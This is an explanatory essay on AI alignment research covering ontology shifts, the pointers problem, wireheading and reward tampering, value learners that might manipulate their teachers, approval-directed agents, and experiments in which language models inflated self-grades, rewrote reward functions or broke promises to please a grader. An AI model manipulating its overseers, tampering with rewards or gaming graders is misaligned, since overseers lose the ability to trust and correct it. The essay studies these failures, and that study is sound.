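Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation extends the agreement to models with many smaller latent variables, each relevant to a different group of observables. A model of a building, for example, might have one variable for the heating system and another for each room. According to *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents*, the agreement theorem for natural latents is a special case. In the ideal case of the general theorem, a variable in one model is a function of its counterpart in the other together with the broader variables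 above it, which is weaker than an exact one-to-one match. In *Condensation and Relevance*, Demski describes the aim as showing that if two agents agree on some objective observables, such as instrument readings, then under further assumptions they will also share a range of abstract concepts. Unlike in a reward maximizer, signals here serve to relate the two models, and the goal refers to what underlies the signals.

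### Goals with no counterpart in the new model

Natural latents do not always exist, even approximately. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* acknowledges that a person and a neural network could make very similar predictions without any faithful mapping between their internal concepts. It still expects such a mapping to exist, because interpretability research suggests that the concepts inside neural networks are not completely alien.

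Wentworth had earlier raised this difficulty about human values, calling it the pointers problem. Demski's follow-up post, also called *The Pointers Problem*, states the central claim that human values are a function of latent variables in people's own model of the world. People care about trees and about other people, but a machine that is supposed to help them may have a model of the world that contains neither. In De Blanc's case, one agent has both an old and a new ontology, whereas here the human has one ontology and the machine has another.

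Demski's example is depression. People talk about it as one hidden condition that causes the symptoms, but many psychologists believe it is a set of phenomena that reinforce one another. Suppose people wanted to eliminate depression but could not grasp the second view, and their AI modelled all the linked phenomena without a variable for depression. The AI's more detailed model ought to make it more helpful, but the model doesn't contain the thing the AI should reduce. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem does not help when applied to each symptom separately, because a symptom such as insomnia does not by itself reveal whether somebody is depressed.

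Demski argues that the AI should not adopt the goal "convince humans depression has been cured", which is the pointers-problem version of warming the thermometer. Nor should it fall back on the flawed human model, since it would then do the job badly. Wentworth proposes finding the most faithful translation between the two ontologies and serving the translated values. Demski thinks this is close but not quite right, partly because there may be no good translation. In that case, the AI should fail gracefully instead of acting on the best of the bad ones. De Blanc's program instead returns the best map it has found for any pair of models, however poor the fit. A designer could make the agent stop when the remaining divergence is too high, but Demski would prefer graceful failure to follow from the definition of the goal, without an extra rule.

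In Demski's alternative, the people who want help may lack the AI's model, but they can form beliefs about whether its estimates track what they care about. Someone might trust a psychiatrist with a doctorate in research psychology and a Nobel Prize for a new theory of depression to judge their depression better than they can. In the same way, an AI should act on models that people believe track what they value. The relevant correlation is between the AI's estimate and the true level of depression, as people understand it, because an AI that aimed to match people's own estimates could succeed by fooling them.

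This still leaves cases in which people do not know what they would want. Demski imagines a community whose whole morality, including honesty and the ban on killing relatives, is based on keeping the ghosts of its ancestors happy. If its members learned that there are no ghosts, they might keep the rules and drop the explanation, drop every rule they had explained by ghosts, or try to work out which rules they would have come to value anyway. One commenter on the post finds this contrived, because most of a person's values don't depend on any single variable in their world model and would go on guiding them much as before. That is probably true of most people and most discoveries. Demski is concerned with the exceptions, where people would not trust their first reaction and would want to think carefully before any person or machine treated it as what they really value.

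## Teaching the goal through human feedback

De Blanc's translation and the theorem on natural latents both start from a goal that somebody has already written down. Many goals are too complicated to write down, so the specifier has to teach them through rewards, answers, labels or ratings. The people who give this feedback are part of the world the agent acts on, so the agent may be able to influence what they teach it.

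### The easy and the hard problem of wireheading

Demski separates two problems. Both can be described by representing the agent's goal as a utility module, which scores possible futures. In the *easy problem*, the agent games its own module. If it aims to maximize whatever the module outputs, it gains by swapping in a module that gives every future the maximum score, just as a person told to follow whatever rules are in a red folder can replace the pages. Dewey's observation-utility maximizer gains nothing from the swap, because it maximizes the function that the module computes now.

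*Embedded Agency* (2019) remarks on how abruptly this design solves the easy problem. A reinforcement learner keeps working against each safeguard a designer tries, but switching to this design removes the problem.

In the *hard problem*, the agent manipulates the people who define the goal. Nobody can write the finished function into the module, because it depends on what certain people want, and the agent has to learn that from them. *Stable Pointers to Value II* notes that the designer must somehow define how much the human likes a plan, and the agent can usually manipulate whatever the designer chooses. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of an agent that drugs people to make its job easier. In the cold room, an agent could save itself work by convincing the occupant that 15 °C is pleasant.

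### Can a value learner steer what it learns?

Dewey's answer to goals that nobody can write out is the value learner, an agent that is uncertain which utility function is right and treats its history as evidence. It picks the action with the highest value of

Σ P(h′ | h, a) × [ Σ P(U | h′) × U(h′) ]

The outer sum runs over complete histories and the inner one over candidate utility functions. The agent scores each predicted history with every candidate and weights each score by how probable that candidate would be at the end of that history.

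*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) shows why the weights must come from the end of the history. In its example, an agent thinks it equally likely that it should bake cakes or cause deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask which goal is right. If it judged its later actions by its present beliefs, asking would be worth 1 and not asking 1.5, so it would kill three people without asking. With Dewey's weights, asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2 and not asking is still worth 1.5, so it asks.

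Dewey also held, according to *Value learners & wireheading*, that if the probabilities of the utility functions are well behaved, the agent cannot deliberately raise the probability of one of them. The claim rests on a general property of Bayesian belief:

Σ P(h′ | h, a) × P(U | h′) = P(U | h)

The average of the agent's possible later beliefs equals its present belief, so it can expect to learn something but can't expect to learn a particular thing that it doesn't already believe. This equality holds when both kinds of probability come from a single consistent set of beliefs in which the agent's actions don't affect which goal is right. Dewey's formula doesn't ensure that, because the designer supplies P(U | h′) and may choose a rule that breaks the equality, such as "whatever the person says is right".

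Suppose the agent in the cold room assigns a probability of 0.9 to goal A, an evenly warm room, and 0.1 to goal B, fresh air. The radiator is weak, so the agent can score only 0.4 on A, but it can score 1 on B by opening the window. Working on one goal doesn't help with the other. If the agent asks the occupant and acts on an honest answer, its expected score is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.46.

The agent could also talk the occupant into asking for fresh air. If it counts the induced answer as evidence, it becomes certain of B and values the plan at 1, so it manipulates the occupant. Its average later belief in B is then 1, although its present belief is 0.1, which violates the equation. If the agent instead recognizes that the occupant would have given this answer whatever they wanted, it learns nothing from the answer and keeps its original beliefs. It then does best by working on A, for 0.9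 × 0.4 = 0.36. Honest listening is now better by 0.10, the value of the information.

Armstrong shows that the equation above is not enough. Suppose the cake-or-death agent can make either three of the easier thing or one of the harder thing, and will find out which is which before it acts. Without guidance, it would make three of the easier thing, which has a 0.5 chance of being right, so it expects 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, a reliable source will tell it that the harder option is right, which lowers its expectation to 1, so it avoids asking. The equation still holds, because the probability of each goal averages 0.5 whether the agent asks or not. Armstrong therefore requires the equation to hold given any further fact, such as "cakes are easy". The agent would then already believe that the easy option is wrong, and would gain nothing by not asking.

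Everitt and Hutter try to stop agents that learn from reward from tampering with their sensors. In their value reinforcement learning, the agent treats reward as evidence about the true utility function. They prove that an action's value still equals its expected reward, so this alone doesn't remove the incentive to tamper. They therefore give the agent two predictions for each state, one of the reward it will receive there and one of the reward it would receive if the evaluator's signal were unaltered. The agent may take an action only if the two predictions agree in every state the action might lead to. Fixing the sensor at 1 normally fails this test, because the agent is certain it will receive a 1 but far from certain that the unaltered signal would be 1.

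In their chess example, the agent assigns probability 2/3 to a utility function that scores a loss at −1 and 1/3 to one that scores it at +1. It can instead reach a neutral position, which both functions score at 0. An unconstrained agent loses on purpose and sets its sensor to report 1. Only the second function fits that evidence, so the agent values the plan at 1. Under the constraint, losing is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position. The proof covers a single action followed by a single reward. The designers must also supply beliefs about the evaluator that match the agent's predictions wherever nobody has tampered with the signal. In a toy test with ten candidate functions, two well-chosen states known to be free of tampering were enough to recover those beliefs.

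*Value learners & wireheading* proposes a simple check for any such design, which is to ask whether the agent would expect to gain from pressing a magic button that rewrites human brains. As a remedy, it suggests having the agent predict its future lessons with a model in which its actions cannot influence them. The agent would then have no reason to press the button, although the model would be false.

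All these repairs assume a right goal that the agent cannot change. If the designer defines the right goal as whatever the occupant wants at the end of the day, an agent that persuades the occupant to want fresh air makes fresh air the right goal, and the occupant's answer is accurate. Fixing the goal at what the occupant wanted in the morning removes the agent's incentive to persuade the occupant, but also stops the agent from responding when the occupant changes their mind for a good reason.

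### Teaching by labeled examples

*Stable Pointers to Value II* considers three ways to teach a machine to build bridges. The simplest is to train a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, on camera recordings with and without bridge-building, and to use its output as the goal. The agent can then meet this goal by playing a film of bridge-building in front of its camera. The teachers can add recordings of television screens with the label "not a bridge", but they cannot foresee every trick, particularly if the agent keeps learning while the classifier stays fixed.

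Demski's second method, model-utility learning, applies the classifier to states of the world model. The agent first learns a model purely to predict well. It then uses the model to infer what was physically happening in each recording, and the classifier learns which physical situations count as building a bridge. The agent should then reject a trick that nobody has labeled because the trick builds no bridge.

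This method can also help an agent keep its goal through an ontological crisis. The labels are attached to the recordings, not to the states of a particular model, so an agent with a new model can use it to work out what happened in each recording and then retrain the classifier on the old labels. As long as it has kept the recordings, it does not need a map between the two models. But the labels determine the goal only for the cases they cover. If every room in the training examples was evenly warm, the labels do not determine how to classify a room with a hot ceiling and a cold floor.

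A worse flaw in the method is that labeling is itself an event in the world, and a good enough model will include it. The classifier may therefore learn "a situation that people recorded for this system and labeled as a bridge" instead of "a bridge". This rival concept always fits the labels at least as well. If the labelers make 10 mistakes in 1,000 recordings, the intended concept matches 990 of the labels and the rival matches all 1,000. A commenter on the post worries that an agent could learn a version of the rival, "things that cause people to include them among the examples", and produce stimuli that affect people's brains.

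Another commenter asks whether this is ordinary overfitting, as when an agent that learned the piano in a green room concludes that playing requires green walls. In that case, the teachers can repaint the room to show the agent that the color doesn't matter. But they can't separate the two bridge concepts with more recordings of the same kind, because that would require an example they had labeled both as a bridge and as not a bridge.

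Demski's third method therefore asks people to judge the agent's hypotheses. In one version, the agent describes an imaginary world that contains a bridge but no people to label it, and asks whether this is a case of bridge-building. The answer is yes under the intended concept but no under the rival, since nobody in that world labeled anything. To ask the question, the agent must turn states of its learned model into descriptions that people can understand, which Demski calls a Pandora's box of its own. A broader rival, "whatever the real teachers would answer", also fits the new labels. An agent that adopted it would again have a reason to influence the teachers.

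### Asking for approval of each action

Demski suspects that it would be better for an agent to learn what a person would want it to do in a given situation than to learn a utility function. This is close to the approval-directed agent proposed by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, which chooses the action that its overseer would rate most highly. The agent uses the overseer's present judgment to evaluate its actions, just as the observation-utility maximizer uses its present utility function, and does not plan to obtain high ratings later. Brainwashing the overseer might earn high ratings afterwards, but the overseer would presumably rate that plan badly beforehand.

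Arbital's *Approval directed agents* points out that the whole system can be much smarter than the overseer if such an agent makes billions of small decisions a second and the overseer can, hypothetically, think hard about each one. The ratings can also be those the overseer would give with powerful computers, many assistants and hindsight.

No real person can rate billions of decisions, so the agent needs a learned stand-in for the overseer. A March 2026 post, *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, discusses two difficulties with this. The stand-in's judgments may differ from the person's, and it's unclear how it could evaluate a plan that relies on science the person has never heard of. (IDA is Christiano's scheme for building these agents, which the post predicts will fail.) The post offers human pride as a working example. Someone who admires an honest friend would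 love the friend's approval but doesn't want to win it by deceit, because they imagine the friend being appalled at the idea. This makes the design more plausible, but the post leaves both difficulties open. In the comments, a reader adds that no feedback loop corrects imagined approval if it drifts away from what is actually good.

### Whether trained agents pursue reward

A commenter on Demski's first post about the easy and hard problems rejects both, arguing that they rest on the mistaken idea that a trained agent tries to maximize reward. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* sets out this position. In training, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, so rewarding a robot for picking up trash builds up routines for recognizing and seeking trash. The robot need not want the reward, or even know that there is one. The essay concludes that deep reinforcement learning,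 which trains neural networks by reward, will not produce agents that primarily value their reward signal. The commenter expects skillful training on human feedback to give an agent good values directly.

Demski concedes that not every reinforcement learner tries by definition to control its reward, and that Dewey was wrong to argue as if they all did. (AIXI does maximize reward by definition, but it is a formula that nobody trained.) But Demski replies that training on reward cannot discourage an agent from caring about the reward process. As in the labeling flaw, an accurate model of whatever actually delivers the reward will predict it at least as well as any rival idea of what the reward is for.

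The commenter answers that order matters: if an agent comes to care about diamonds before it learns that it is in training, acting on its existing values may already earn the reward, leaving little for later training to change. Demski disagrees, though with low confidence, and suspects that the order in which a deep network receives evidence makes little difference, at least for language models. The ordering argument looks weak for language models in any case, since they have read about rewards and graders before their reinforcement learning begins. But Demski's point is about what training cannot rule out, so it leaves open how often training produces a reward seeker.

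### What experiments on trained agents have found

The self-grading experiment, in which small language models inflated their own grades, fits the commenter's account well. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, the model wrote its grade as a number, and 500 rounds of training strengthened whatever outputs had received more reward than the recent average. Training could therefore favor high numbers even if the model had no notion of reward. Inflation was also much smaller, at about 0.20, when the models classified film reviews, a clearer task than the summaries.

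In a 2024 experiment, Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game, and some models then rewrote their own reward function without being trained to. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), this happened in less than one percent of cases, and further training against gaming did not eliminate it. The review also cautions that such a training sequence may not arise naturally.

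*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence against the commenter. A model whose goal is to please its grader behaves like one whose goal is to do the task, as long as the grader rewards the task, so the researchers changed what the model believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

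The models were snapshots of OpenAI's o3 taken during reinforcement learning, without safety training. A late snapshot broke the promise 87 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 9 percent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early snapshot the figures were 40 and 24 percent, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78 during training. In a separate test, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat for reward raised its average shift towards the grader's supposed preference from 33 to 86 points.

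These results are strong evidence against the view that reward only shapes habits, because the late snapshot's behavior depended heavily on what it believed would earn reward. They do not show that the snapshot valued reward for its own sake, because the definition Højmark and colleagues use also covers a model that pleases its grader for some other purpose, such as avoiding modification.

Tampering can also ruin training even when it is not the way to earn the most reward. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained agents in a small grid world to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents earned reward for reaching the goal and for relieving three simulated needs that grew over time, which were for new views, for grasping things and for opening doors. In some runs, the agent also had an action that reset all three needs to zero. Agents with this action solved the task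 in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, agents succeeded in 0 of 20 runs with the action and 20 of 20 without it.

Metoyer's calculations show that the agents had failed to learn the task, rather than choosing easy satisfaction over work. An agent cannot gain more reward from relief than the total need it starts with, which caps that reward at 0.75 per episode. On each of 200 sampled layouts of the first task, an agent that pressed the reset once or twice and then walked to the goal could earn at least 1.46, so a true reward maximizer would have solved the task. The trained agents earned about 0.7. Their actions had stayed close to random, and at the slower rate of need growth they pressed the reset less often than a random agent would. A penalty of 0.1 per press brought the success rate to 20 of 20, while a penalty of 0.01 gave only 3 of 20.

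Metoyer's result gives a specifier a reason to keep resettable signals out of training, even when the maximum reward from them is small. It isn't evidence for or against Hibbard's design, because the agents learned their behavior directly from reward and did not compute utility from the states of a learned world model. The same is true of the self-grading models and the o3 snapshots.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) comes closer to testing the idea behind Dewey's agent. When an experience brings a surprising reward, the agent trains one copy of itself with that experience and another without it. It scores both copies using its current estimate of value, and learns from the experience only if the copy trained with it scores at least as well as the other. In four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks,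 with ten runs each, ordinary learners exploited the faulty rewards, while agents that checked their updates performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward.

The method needs initial data free of hacking, so that the first estimate of value is roughly right. If that estimate is always within ε of the truth, the agent rejects every update that would lower its true performance by more than 2ε. One grid world contains a small delusion box, a bucket that makes every tomato plant look watered. For this test, the researchers gave the agent a model free of the delusion for scoring its copies. The test therefore supports judging changes by present values, but it does not cover the hardest part of Hibbard's design, learning an accurate model.

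Testing whether a goal survives a change of ontology would require replacing a working agent's world model and then checking what the agent pursues. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) describes a procedure for something close to the first step. The procedure replaces the language model that runs an agent, keeps the agent's externally stored identity fixed, and uses an independent model to judge how far the agent's behavior drifts. It also runs the same model with and without the stored identity to see whether the identity helps or harms. But a language model combines knowledge of the world with habits of behavior, so drift could come from a change in either. Steady behavior wouldn't settle the question either, because an agent could answer every test question about heating as before even if its concept of "room temperature" now referred to the temperature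 of the air at the ceiling.
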